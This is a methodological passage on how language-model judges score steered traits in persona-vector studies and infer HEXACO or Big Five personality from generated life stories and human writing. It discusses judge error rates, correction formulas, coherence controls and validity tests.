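The judge's prompt, which Izawa and colleagues reproduce, contains the trait's name and definition, the question and the model's answer. For "evil", the definition includes seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering to humans. The judge replies with a number, or with REFUSAL if the model declined to answer. The prompt omits the instruction behind the answer and whether, or how strongly, the researcher steered the model. The judge is therefore blind to the condition, but not to the trait the researcher is looking for.

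Geng and colleagues tell the judge slightly less. Their judge sees both ends of a scale, where 0 means the response strongly reflects one end, 50 means it is neutral, and 100 means it strongly reflects the other. The judge can't tell from the prompt which end the writer was supposed to show, but the response itself might reveal it. A model answering as Petyr Baelish could mention people or places from the series, and the judge could then rely on the character's reputation.

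These prompts also don't stop an answer from naming the trait. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a judge to score how strongly a steered text expresses a concept. The judge is told that the concept may appear without its label and that it should judge by meaning. This instruction helps a text that only implies the concept but doesn't penalize one that simply uses the word, so it is weaker than any of the keyword controls in the previous section.

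Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered a model while it continued sentences about a man called Alex. One continuation they print states that Alex "gets off on being evil", and the judge gave it 94.8 for evil. In another example, someone has asked Alex to assess an overly optimistic plan, and the model continues that he "would have been told that he had the greatest potential for achievement". The judge gave this 77.1 for sycophancy, although Alex seems to be receiving the flattery rather than giving it. The judge may have responded to the praise without tracking who was praising whom, the kind of mistake that also occurs when word vectors are averaged.

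### From token probabilities to a score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a number or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A judge could simply print its most likely number, but Geng and colleagues instead take an average over all the whole numbers from 0 to 100, weighted by their probabilities. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) gives the general formula and traces it to G-Eval, an earlier method for grading text. If P(k) is the probability of the number k, then

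score = Σ k × P(k) / Σ P(k)

with both sums running over the permitted numbers. The division ensures that the weights add up to 1 even if the judge gives some probability to other words. In this invented example, the judge is undecided about one answer:

| Next token | Probability | Share among numbers | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 35 |
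| 80 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 32 |
| REFUSAL | 0.20 | none | none |

The score is 2 + 35 + 32 = 69. If the judge had assigned the small probability it gave 20 to 90 instead, the score would have been 76, although 70 would still have been the most likely number. Averaging therefore preserves differences that a single printed number would hide, and it gives the same result whenever the probabilities are the same.

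The average score is 50 whether the judge puts all its probability on 50 or splits it equally between 0 and 100. On Geng and colleagues' scale, 50 means neutral, so an answer rated as equally likely to be very kind or very cruel would score the same as one with no sign of either. Dividing by the total probability of the numbers also causes trouble when the judge gives most of its probability to REFUSAL. If REFUSAL has a probability of 0.95 and the number 90 has a probability of 0.05, the formula returns 90. A researcher needs a rule for this case, such as discarding any answer for which the numbers have a low total probability.

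A score has no fixed meaning outside the judge that produced it, and a score of 69 does not mean a 69% chance that the trait is present. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated one experiment with a judge from another developer, the measured effect of steering dialogues towards evil rose from 19 points to 46, although the two judges had led to almost identical vectors. Geng and colleagues consider fine differences in such scores unreliable, so they only separate responses scoring below 30 from those scoring above 70 and discard the rest.

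### Agreement on extreme pairs

Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, against two people. Each comparison paired an answer that the judge had scored below 20 for a trait with one it had scored above 70. One person agreed with the judge on 109 of 120 pairs and the other on 173 of 190, or 91% in both cases. Agreement was highest for evil and impoliteness, at 93% to 97%, and lowest for humour, at 86% to 87%.

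This is good evidence that a very large difference in score usually reflects a difference that people can see. It is much weaker evidence about the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, because the judge's own scores determined which answers were tested. A malicious answer that the judge scored at 40 would have been excluded. The test also left out every comparison between similar answers, where a judge is most likely to make mistakes.

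Suppose we draw 1,000 pairs at random from a set of answers. In 200 of them, the judge's two scores are far apart, and people agree with the judge on 91%. In the other 800, the scores are closer, and people agree on 65%. Overall agreement is (182 + 520) / 1,000, or about 70%, but a researcher who tested only the 200 pairs with widely different scores would report 91%.

Comparing two answers is also easier than deciding whether one answer shows a trait. A person who guesses will agree with the judge on about half the pairs. And the comparison can't show whether the judge sets the right threshold for the trait. Suppose the judge scores every blunt answer above 70 for impoliteness. If each blunt answer is paired with a friendly one, people will agree that the blunt answer is less polite, and the judge will pass the test even though it counts ordinary directness as rudeness.

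The human check left out scores between 20 and 70, which matters for the study's own results. Humour was the hardest of the four traits to induce in the main model, OLMo-3-7B. One steered continuation, in which two people argue about whether a freezer is really an icebox, scored 39.6. An increase in mild humour like this consists largely of scores in that unchecked range. The study acknowledges that some fine differences between stages of training depend on how the judge interprets a trait. Its larger effects are more reliable. For evil, unsteered answers averaged about 2 out of 100, so answers above 70 stand out clearly.

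### A check across the judge's range

Geng and colleagues tested whether traits that go together in people's impressions of fictional characters also go together in a model's activations. The two patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.77. The judge placed each response at the requested end of a personality scale, in the middle or at the opposite end. To check the judge, the researchers picked ten scales at random and sampled 100 responses from them, in proportion to how often the judge had chosen each placement. Opposite-end responses were rare, so the researchers included at least one for each scale.

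Four annotators read each response and chose either end of the scale or "hard to say". They saw the situation, the response and the two trait words, but not the instruction or the judge's score. Pairs of annotators agreed on 76% of responses on average, and the judge agreed with the annotators on 73%.

The two studies also differ in their traits, their texts and the number of answers people could choose from, so the difference between 73% and 91% doesn't measure how much extreme pairs inflate agreement. But 73% is the more useful guide to how a judge handles a single response. The annotators disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, so a judge couldn't match all of them, and this one agreed with them almost as often as they agreed with one another.

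The researchers also compared the judge with the most common human answer to each response, counting ties as "hard to say". The judge accepted 82% of the responses in which people saw the requested trait (its sensitivity) and 37% of those in which they did not (its false-positive rate). The false-positive rate is high partly because the model was asked to show the trait in every response, so many of those without it were probably borderline. The judge might do better on neutral text, which this check did not include.

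When responses are used to build vectors, the kind of error matters as well as the number, because ambiguous responses weaken a vector while opposite ones push it in the wrong direction. Of the responses that the judge accepted, people agreed with it on 79%, found 15% ambiguous and saw the opposite trait in 6%. Geng and colleagues also tried stricter cut-offs of 10 and 90, which barely changed the pattern of relations between traits. This is reassuring, but they chose the stricter set from responses that had already passed the first filter, so the test can't show what that filter wrongly excluded.

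### When steering damages the text

A steered model can produce text unlike anything in these checks. If the added vector is too strong, sentences lose their connection to one another or to the question, and the judge has to look for a trait in text that may convey very little. Izawa and colleagues found that standard tests can miss this problem. Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for five of six traits, even at strengths where the model's answers were already incoherent.

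In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations into a very large number of components, called features, and find those that make the model write with a particular emotion. They steered two models with one feature at a time and asked judges to choose the emotion from a list of 12.

A single judge often confused similar emotions, for instance mistaking horror for dread or embarrassment for awkwardness. Presa and de Oliveira therefore used five models as judges and accepted a label only if at least three chose it. A feature counted as the feature for an emotion only if at least four of its seven samples received that emotion's label and no other emotion's label appeared more than once.

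Presa and de Oliveira also steered with features picked at random. One of these made Llama 3.1 8B produce incoherent text, which the panel labelled "confusion" in six of seven samples, so it met the requirements for a confusion feature. They write that without the random control, they would have accepted any feature that broke the model's coherence as one that expresses confusion.

Majority voting didn't help because the judges made the same mistake, and voting only removes errors that differ from judge to judge, such as one judge's preference for "dread". A significance test against random guessing wouldn't have caught the mistake either, because it would only have ruled out guessing, which was already an unlikely explanation. Five judges who guessed independently among 12 labels would reach a majority for "confusion" in about one text in 200, so six such majorities in seven texts would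 look like overwhelming evidence.

The list of answers contributed to the problem because it contained 12 emotions and no option for text that expresses none of them. A reader who has to pick an emotion for a jumble of words could reasonably choose "confusion". The experts who labelled steered stories for signs of aphasia had a separate class for jumbled output.

The wording of the question also affects the result. Presa and de Oliveira asked the judges whether a text "primarily expresses" an emotion and, separately, whether it "plausibly evokes" it. Llama covered far more emotions than Google's Gemma 2 9B under the first, stricter wording, but the two models were nearly equal under the second. They explain that Llama tended to name the emotion, while Gemma conveyed it through scenes and images. In a study of hidden traits, the stricter question may therefore penalise texts that keep the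 trait hidden.

### Controls for damaged text

Persona-vector studies usually also score responses for coherence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a separate judge that considers only fluency, grammar, structure and relevance. Scoring the trait and coherence separately matters because a text can score high on one and low on the other. Moskvoretskii and colleagues print a continuation in which Alex recommends "Kill them" as a way to influence people, and the text then turns into an unrelated story about a shooting. It scored 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence.

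A researcher can exclude answers below some level of coherence, but this changes which answers she compares. If strong steering makes half of a model's answers incoherent, the remaining half may be the ones it affected least. She should therefore report how many answers she removed from each condition and the trait scores before removal.

As a more direct check, Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with random vectors of the same strength as their persona vectors, and with vectors built from the real answers after randomly swapping the labels "trait" and "opposite". Neither kind raised the scores for evil, so the judge did not simply mistake disturbed text for malice. But scores for sycophancy mostly fell, so a researcher trying to make a model less sycophantic could see some improvement just from disturbing it.

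A random vector may damage a model's coherence less than a persona vector of equal strength. Izawa and colleagues saw coherence fall especially fast when they pushed a model towards unusual behaviour, as many persona vectors do. A fair control would produce text about as incoherent as the steered text, even if this requires a stronger random vector.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even on coherent text, a judge's mistakes change the size of an effect. Suppose a researcher counts every answer that scores at least 50 as showing the trait. Let s be the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The share of answers that it marks is then

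observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the equation for the observed rate. Both papers estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a smaller collection of texts with trusted labels.

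If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 marks 30% of steered answers and 20% of unsteered ones, the true rates are (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 28.6% and (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 14.3%. In 1,000 steered answers, about 286 show the trait, and the judge finds 229 of them. It also wrongly marks 71 of the other 714, for a total of 300. Steering raised the observed rate by half, or 10 percentage points, but it doubled the true rate, an increase of 14.3 points.

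When the error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by s − f, which is 0.7 here. As long as s is larger than f, the judge's errors make the effect look smaller but can't create one where none exists or reverse its direction.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If the judge wrongly marks 4 of 40 calibration texts that lack the trait, the estimate for f is 10%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 23%. With an observed rate of 20% and a sensitivity of 0.8, the corrected rate is 21% at the lower end of that interval and an impossible negative number at the upper end, so the researcher could say little about how common the trait is.

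### When the errors differ between conditions

Steering can change the judge's error rates as well as the text. The judge may make more false positives on damaged or melodramatic writing than on ordinary writing. Suppose the trait is present in 20% of both steered and unsteered answers, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both, but its false-positive rate is 5% for unsteered answers and 15% for steered ones. The judge then marks 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 20% of the unsteered answers and 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 28% of the steered ones, even though steering has no effect on the trait. The table compares this with the earlier case.

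| False-positive rate | True rate, unsteered | True rate, steered | Observed rate, unsteered | Observed rate, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in both conditions | 14.3% | 28.6% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% unsteered, 15% steered | 20% | 20% | 20% | 28% |

The observed results look similar, but in the second case the whole difference comes from the judge. Subtracting the unsteered score from the steered score, as persona-vector studies do, cancels only the errors that are the same in both conditions, so it doesn't remove this difference.

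The correction makes the false effect larger if the researcher measures the error rates only on unsteered text and uses them for both conditions. The unsteered rate stays at 20%, but the steered rate becomes (0.28 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 30.7%, so the false difference grows from 8 points to almost 11. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this problem for comparisons between models and finds that the bias grows as s − f shrinks. In Geng and colleagues' check, s − f is 0.82 − 0.37 = 0.45, and dividing by 0.45 more than doubles any false difference.

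Researchers should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each condition, by having people label a sample of texts from each without knowing which condition a text came from. The sample should cover the judge's whole range of scores and include text as damaged as the steered answers. This takes more labeling than checking a few dozen extreme pairs, but it measures the errors that can produce a false effect.

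## Life stories written from personality profiles

In the persona-vector studies, a judge scores one trait at a time, usually in a short answer. In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) had a judge infer a whole personality profile from a life story. They started with personality questionnaires completed by 290 people. One model turned each person's answers into a description, a second used the description to write a life story, and a third, the judge, filled in the questionnaire again from the story alone. They call this a round trip because it starts and ends with questionnaire scores. If the final scores resemble the original ones, the story conveyed the personality and the judge detected it.

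### The HEXACO questionnaire

The questionnaire measures six broad areas of personality, called domains. Its name, HEXACO, comes from letters in the domain names. The table condenses Lee and Ashton's definitions, from *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, of people at either end of each domain.

| Domain | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | Don't manipulate people or feel entitled to status | Flatter people for favours and bend rules for profit |
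| Emotionality | Worry under stress and look for support | Stay calm and feel detached from others |
| Extraversion | Enjoy company and speak confidently to groups | Feel awkward when others are watching |
| Agreeableness | Forgive easily and keep their temper | Hold grudges and anger quickly |
| Conscientiousness | Plan, work hard and check for mistakes | Act on impulse and tolerate errors |
| Openness to experience | Enjoy art, ideas and unusual people | Have little interest in art or new ideas |

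The participants completed the 60-item version, which has ten statements for each domain. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, and the domain score is the average, after reversing the ratings for statements that describe the low end. The better-known Big Five model has no honesty-humility domain. The SAPA Project, which studies personality, notes that extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are very similar in the two models, but agreeableness and emotionality differ substantially from their Big Five counterparts.

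### From answers to story and back

The main version of the round trip had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 received a participant's 60 answers, the six domain scores and scores for nine other scales, which covered trust, social anxiety and psychopathic traits. It also received some biographical facts and a note on the person's appearance. From these it wrote a description of about 1,000 words, beginning "You are someone who...", with examples of how the person behaves.
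2. GPT-4.1 played this person in a life-story interview with 24 questions about key scenes, challenges and values. The result was about 8,000 words long.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge, read the interview and rated the narrator on all 60 statements. It saw neither the original answers nor the description, although the statements revealed which traits to look for.

The judge's scores correlated with the participants' own scores at an average of 0.750 across the domains, ranging from 0.682 for conscientiousness to 0.825 for extraversion. The nine other scales were harder to recover, with correlations of 0.314 to 0.645.

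Sonnet also scored the descriptions directly, and the average correlation was 0.882. So Sonnet doesn't recover the scores perfectly even when the text states the personality openly, and turning the description into a story lowers the correlation by a further 0.13.

### The comparison with people who retake the test

Wigler and colleagues describe 0.750 as 85% of the "human ceiling", meaning how closely people's scores match when they take the questionnaire twice. The retest figures come from *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (2022). Henry, Thielmann and colleagues gave a 100-item version to 416 people twice, about 13 days apart, and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.92, depending on the domain. The median for the 60-item version was 0.86, and using that as the ceiling would raise 85% to 87%.

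However, retest reliability is not a ceiling for this task. People's scores change between occasions because some of their answers depend on the day, but the round trip uses answers from only one day. Opus wrote each description from those answers, including any the person would have changed two weeks later, and the researchers checked the judge against the same answers. A round trip that lost no information would therefore reach 1, not 0.88.

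Henry and colleagues also list correlations between people's self-ratings and ratings by someone who knows them, with a median of 0.54 across the domains. Sonnet came closer than this to the participants' questionnaires after reading one invented story about each of them. But the stories were based on the questionnaires themselves, whereas a friend has to infer personality from behaviour, so the result doesn't mean that Sonnet is a better judge of character than a friend.

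### Why a planted trait is easier to find

Personality is only one influence on what people write about their lives, along with their mood, their readers and what happened to them. GPT-4.1, by contrast, worked mainly from a page of personality description, with instructions to play that person. Its stories were also more than three times as long as the real life-story interviews in *Personality Prediction from Life Stories using Language Models* (2025), which averaged 2,513 words. Some of the questions also invite narrators to describe themselves, including one that Wigler and colleagues added: "How do you think others perceive you?"

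Wigler and colleagues cite earlier studies of human-written or spoken text that reached correlations of 0.37 to 0.53, but they warn against a direct comparison. For the participants' own three-minute conversations, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.42.

The models may also share associations that don't hold for real people. If language models associate honesty with owning a dog, for example, Opus might give honest people dogs, GPT-4.1 would write about the dogs, and Sonnet would rate the dog owners as honest. Sonnet's ratings would then correlate with the original honesty scores even if real dog owners were no more honest than anyone else. A high correlation therefore shows that a model can recover the scores from the stories, but not that people with those scores would tell such stories.

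Wigler and colleagues tested whether the stories reflected real behaviour by having models rate ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, in the stories and in the real conversations of 248 participants. The correlations between the two sets of ratings were weak, from 0.08 for humour to 0.27 for vulnerability. They count nine of the ten as significant, but only five meet their own threshold of p < 0.005. Opus had also received biographical facts taken from these conversations, so some of the correlation may have come from those facts rather than the personality scores.

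Asking people is a more direct way to test such conventions. In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) generated multiple-choice questions in which one option was meant to suit a person with a particular trait, such as a long layover for an anxious traveller. They gave these questions to people with that trait, and 91% approved of the intended option. A full test would also ask people without the trait, since most travellers might prefer the long layover.

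### Matching stories to masked profiles

The descriptions contained biographical facts, so a narrator's job or home town might reveal which profile a story came from. To test whether personality alone was enough to identify the profile, Wigler and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash remove the biography from the descriptions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked that none remained. A judge then read a story and tried to choose the matching profile from five. The other four belonged to randomly chosen participants. Each of the 290 stories appeared in three such trials, for a total of 870.

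Haiku chose correctly in 79.4% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in 79.0%, compared with 20% by chance. Gemini reached 95.2%. Wigler and colleagues suspect that Gemini had an advantage because it had produced the masked profiles, so they treat the other two results as the main ones. Gemini might simply be better at matching. Repeating the test with profiles masked by another model would distinguish between these explanations.

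Biographical details can't explain the matches, because the masked profiles no longer contained any. But the judge could still have matched stories to profiles by shared details of behaviour, such as a habit of rehearsing phone calls. Matching stories to the bare questionnaire scores would remove this shortcut.

The test also doesn't show how Sonnet arrived at its questionnaire scores, because the stories it read still contained biographical details. It might, for example, have rated an accountant as conscientious because of the job.

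### Searching for copied statements

Sonnet could also have scored well if the narrators had repeated the questionnaire's statements. To check, Wigler and colleagues compared every sentence in the stories, about 2.3 million words in total, with all 60 statements. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. No pair scored above 0.7.

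This rules out stories that copy statements as whole sentences but allows a lot of paraphrase. One HEXACO statement is "I would be quite bored by a visit to an art gallery". If a narrator says "A visit to an art gallery would bore me", the two sentences share 7 of 14 distinct words, which gives 0.5. If the narrator repeats the exact statement but adds "and my wife knows not to ask", the overlap is 12 of 18, or 0.67.

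The stories do contain sentences of this general kind. On average, each has about eight self-descriptions that overlap in theme with a questionnaire statement. The paper doesn't describe any ban on trait words, so a narrator could call herself organised and the check would not detect it. The check is therefore a weaker keyword control than the ban on emotion words in Anthropic's stories.

A separate analysis suggests what the judge could use. The content of the stories was strongly related to the participants' personalities. For example, models' ratings of how vulnerable a narrator seemed had a correlation of 0.744 with the participant's emotionality score. Sentence length and paragraph structure were almost unrelated to personality.

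### The default personality

Wigler and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast tell life stories without any personality profile. Sonnet rated these narrators as unusually honest, conscientious and unemotional. They scored 4.4 to 4.8 for honesty-humility, compared with a human average of 3.43. Gemini's and Grok's narrators scored 4.6 and 4.1 for conscientiousness (human average 3.69) and 2.8 and 2.2 for emotionality (human average 3.29).

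When the models answered the questionnaire about themselves, their answers were more extreme, with all three scoring about 5 for honesty-humility and conscientiousness and between 1.0 and 1.3 for emotionality.

The default is fairly stable. Across five stories written by the same model without a profile, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.19, compared with 0.55 to 0.75 across the stories written from the 290 participants' profiles. This also shows that the profiles made the narrators differ much more from one another.

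But the profiles did not completely remove the default. In the paper's analysis of GPT-4.1's stories, the descriptions were 0.50 points too high on honesty-humility when scored by a model, and writing the stories added another 0.37. The total is 0.87 points on a five-point scale, more than a standard deviation.

Wigler and colleagues divide the 0.37 into a default of +1.78 and a correction of −1.41 from the profile. The +1.78 is hard to reconcile with their human average of 3.43, because the maximum score of 5 is only 1.57 points above that average. The total of 0.37 doesn't depend on how they divide it.

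### High correlation with a large error

A judge's scores can be almost a full point too high on average and still correlate strongly with the true scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The invented scores below are two judges' ratings of five people's honesty.

| | Own score | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Person 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
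| Person 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Person 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Person 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Correlation with own score | | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average size of error | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Judge A ranks the five people correctly, but rates the least honest person as average and the most honest as perfect. Judge B makes smaller errors even though it can't tell them apart. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) reports a similar result for models scoring real interviews. DeepSeek had the smallest errors on several questionnaire items, although its correlations were the weakest on average.

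Correlation is the right measure if a researcher only wants to rank people. If she wants to know whether a particular story portrays a dishonest person, or how a group of stories compares with human averages, she also needs to know the size of the errors. If the error is constant, she could measure it on stories with known scores and subtract it. Subtraction works less well if a default pulls every narrator towards honesty, because the error is then largest for the least honest people.

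### Biased judges or honest narrators

Wigler and colleagues attribute the default to training the models have in common. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, which could affect both the narrators a model invents and the scores it gives. As evidence, they report that two judges with different architectures showed almost the same pattern of bias, with a correlation of 0.994.

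This makes it unlikely that the bias is a quirk of one judge, but it doesn't show that the judges are wrong. Suppose that models given no profile write about people who return lost wallets, keep tidy desks and stay calm at funerals. Two accurate judges would both rate these narrators as honest, conscientious and unemotional, and they would agree almost perfectly. These stories aren't based on any participant's questionnaire, so there are no correct scores to compare the ratings with, and a fictional narrator can be more honest than the average person without that being an error.

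*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Its results suggest that this training shifts Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits. The scores came from questionnaires in which the models described themselves, so the result doesn't show that training has the same effect on invented narrators or on judging.

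Questionnaires may also exaggerate the default. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites research in which models gave more desirable answers once they could infer that someone was evaluating them. This could help explain why the models' own questionnaire answers were more extreme than their stories.

The judges probably contribute to the bias too. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested gave far too many high scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and they were scoring the words of real interviewees, so no writer model could have caused the bias. But that study used different models and a different questionnaire, so its results don't show how much of the bias in the life stories comes from the judges.

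Human ratings of the stories could help to settle this, but nobody collected any. The default would lie mainly in the writing if readers who didn't know how the stories were produced also found the narrators unusually honest, and mainly in the judging if they found them ordinary.

### Anthropic models at both ends

Anthropic makes both Opus, which wrote the descriptions, and Sonnet, which scored the stories. Models from one developer may associate a trait with similar signs, which could make it easier for Sonnet than for an unrelated judge to recover the scores. Wigler and colleagues therefore tried other writers and judges. The table shows the average correlation for some of these pairs. Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which generates text by a different process from the other writers.

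| Writer of the story | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.728 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.744 | 0.736 | not listed |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.740 | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Mercury 2 | 0.693 | 0.697 | 0.654 |

The paper reports correlations of 0.719 to 0.750 for nine pairs of writer and judge. Its detailed results list only eight pairs for the first three writers, because they leave out Gemini's scores for its own stories. Correlations were lower for some of the other writers. For Sonnet's stories, which covered a subset of 154 participants, they were 0.670 and 0.628 with the two judges from other developers.

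For GPT-4.1's stories, replacing Sonnet with a judge from another developer lowers the correlation by only 0.01 to 0.02. The link between Opus and Sonnet therefore explains very little of the 0.750 correlation, and Sonnet's small lead might just mean it is a better judge. Pairing the two OpenAI models gave no visible advantage either, since Sonnet did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on GPT-4.1's stories.

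However, Opus wrote the descriptions for every pair, so every round trip involved an Anthropic model. In a separate test, the researchers compared Opus with other description writers on the 15 profiles that were hardest for models to portray. After a review step, the correlation was 0.896 for GPT-5.4's descriptions and 0.910 for Opus's. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on Opus, but 15 profiles are too few to be sure.

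Using models from different developers also doesn't make them independent. Wigler and colleagues acknowledge that all their models learned from large amounts of English web text, so they could share the invented convention about dog owners. Another judge, OLMo, learned only from a public collection of text that doesn't include the participants' data. Its correlation was 0.611, so a judge can reach that correlation without having seen the data in training, but OLMo could still share the other models' conventions.

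And because the comparison between pairs uses only correlations, it can't reveal whether one judge is more generous than another.

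## Judging the personality of human writers

Wigler and colleagues knew which personality each life story was supposed to convey because they had assigned it to the writer. People who write for their own purposes are not given a personality to convey. A student who introduces herself on a course forum to find study partners may reveal her personality, but only incidentally. The reference label for texts like hers usually comes from a self-report questionnaire.

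Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five traits. Openness, conscientiousness and extraversion are much the same as in HEXACO, but agreeableness here means empathy and cooperation. The fifth trait, neuroticism, means emotional instability. Each trait is a continuous scale, and most people fall between the extremes.

### Three views of the same person

Suppose a teacher called Nadia finds socializing exhausting. She chats easily with parents at school events, then goes home and speaks to nobody until morning. She rates herself low on extraversion in a questionnaire. A colleague who has often seen her at these events rates her high. A stranger who reads her complaint to an airline can't say much about her extraversion but thinks she is disagreeable.

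All three judge carefully, but from different evidence. Nadia knows how she feels after the event, the colleague knows how she behaves at it, and the stranger has only one text, which Nadia wrote to get a refund. A text's purpose can greatly affect how its writer comes across. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Derner and colleagues asked 155 Czech participants to write a job application, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology. The same person will probably seem more agreeable in the apology than in the complaint, even though both texts are paired with the same questionnaire score.

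A judge rates Nadia from a stranger's position, but researchers compare its ratings with her own. Even people who know someone well agree only moderately with that person's self-ratings, with a median correlation of 0.54 in Henry and colleagues' figures. A correlation of 0.4 from one text would therefore be respectable, and one close to 1 would suggest that the text contained the questionnaire answers.

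### Diaries and streams of thought

The most favourable recent evidence comes from people talking about their own lives. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) used two samples, one of spontaneous streams of thought and one of daily video diaries. Seven commercial models scored the Big Five from the words alone, without any training on labelled examples ("zero-shot"). According to *Say what's on your mind*, the University of Michigan's public summary of the study, the samples included more than 160 people in total, and the models answered personality questions as they predicted each person would.

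Wright and colleagues report that the models' scores agreed with writers' self-reports about as well as established benchmarks do, or better. These benchmarks include ratings by people who know the writer and machine-learning models built for the task. In its account of the study, the university goes further and suggests that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do, but it acknowledges that the study did not test the models against friends or family. The comparison relies on figures from other research, which may have involved different people and questionnaires.

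The sample is also small for estimating a correlation precisely. Even with all 160 people in one analysis, an observed correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.26 to 0.52.

The average of the seven models' scores agreed with self-report better than any single model's scores did. A standard formula shows when to expect this. If each of k judges has a correlation of r with self-report, and any two judges have a correlation of c with each other, then

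correlation of the average = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × c))

With seven judges and r = 0.40, averaging raises the correlation to 0.46 if c is 0.7, but only to 0.42 if c is 0.9. Averaging, like majority voting, cancels only the errors that differ between judges.

Models share some errors in judging people. WAM's *SPbU scientists test how accurately AI can create psychological profile of person* (2026), a news agency report, describes a Russian study in which five models used interviews with 645 people to predict their answers to psychological tests. The models generally overestimated kindness and honesty and underestimated narcissism and psychopathy. Averaging the predictions of models that share this favourable bias would not remove it.

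Other studies of graded scores are less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read people's Facebook status updates, and their scores correlated with self-reports at an average of 0.29. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that agreement with self-reports improved as researchers adapted the scoring method to the task, and that zero-shot models did worst.

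The kind of text may explain part of the difference. Di Cursi and colleagues describe an experiment by Peters and colleagues in which 600 people chatted with GPT-4. When the model's role was to assess personality, its scores correlated with self-reports at about 0.44 on average. It did worst when it acted as a neutral assistant. People reveal more when someone asks about them, and they also tend to write about themselves in a diary.

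### Convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

If a judge's extraversion scores agree with writers' self-reported extraversion, that is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that two measures of the same trait give similar results. Researchers measure the agreement with a correlation, which is more convincing if the two measures are obtained in very different ways, such as a judge's reading of a diary and a friend's rating of the writer.

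Discriminant validity means that a measure of one trait, such as extraversion, is not really measuring a different one. Convergent validity doesn't show this. To test for discriminant validity, a researcher correlates the judge's score for each trait with the self-reported scores for all five, which gives 25 correlations. The five that pair a trait with itself should be clearly the highest. The invented figures below show how a judge can pass the convergent test and fail this one.

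| Judge's extraversion score comes from | Correlation with self-reported extraversion | With self-reported agreeableness | With self-reported conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of sociability | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| How likeable the writer seems | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Both judges look equally good if the researcher publishes only the first column. The judge that responds to likeability would probably give similar scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and all three would agree with self-report to some extent. The favourable view of people in the Russian study makes this a realistic risk. A full test also needs the correlations among the self-reported traits, because some overlap between traits is real.

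Predictive validity means that scores predict something outside the test, such as behaviour or health. Checking this requires an outcome recorded separately from the text. Wright and colleagues found that the models' scores predicted daily behaviours and mental-health outcomes. The university's account lists emotions, stress, social behaviour and whether people had received a mental-health diagnosis or sought treatment.

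A rating that matches a diagnosis someone already has does not predict it in the everyday sense, and the text may mention the diagnosis. If a woman talks about her therapist in a video diary, a judge could rate her high on neuroticism for that reason, and the rating would then "predict" that she had sought treatment. A stricter test would remove such mentions, use outcomes from after the diary, and check whether the judge's scores improve on a prediction from the questionnaire alone. According to the university's account, it is an open question whether AI could outperform self-reports in predicting major life outcomes.

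### Yes-or-no trait labels

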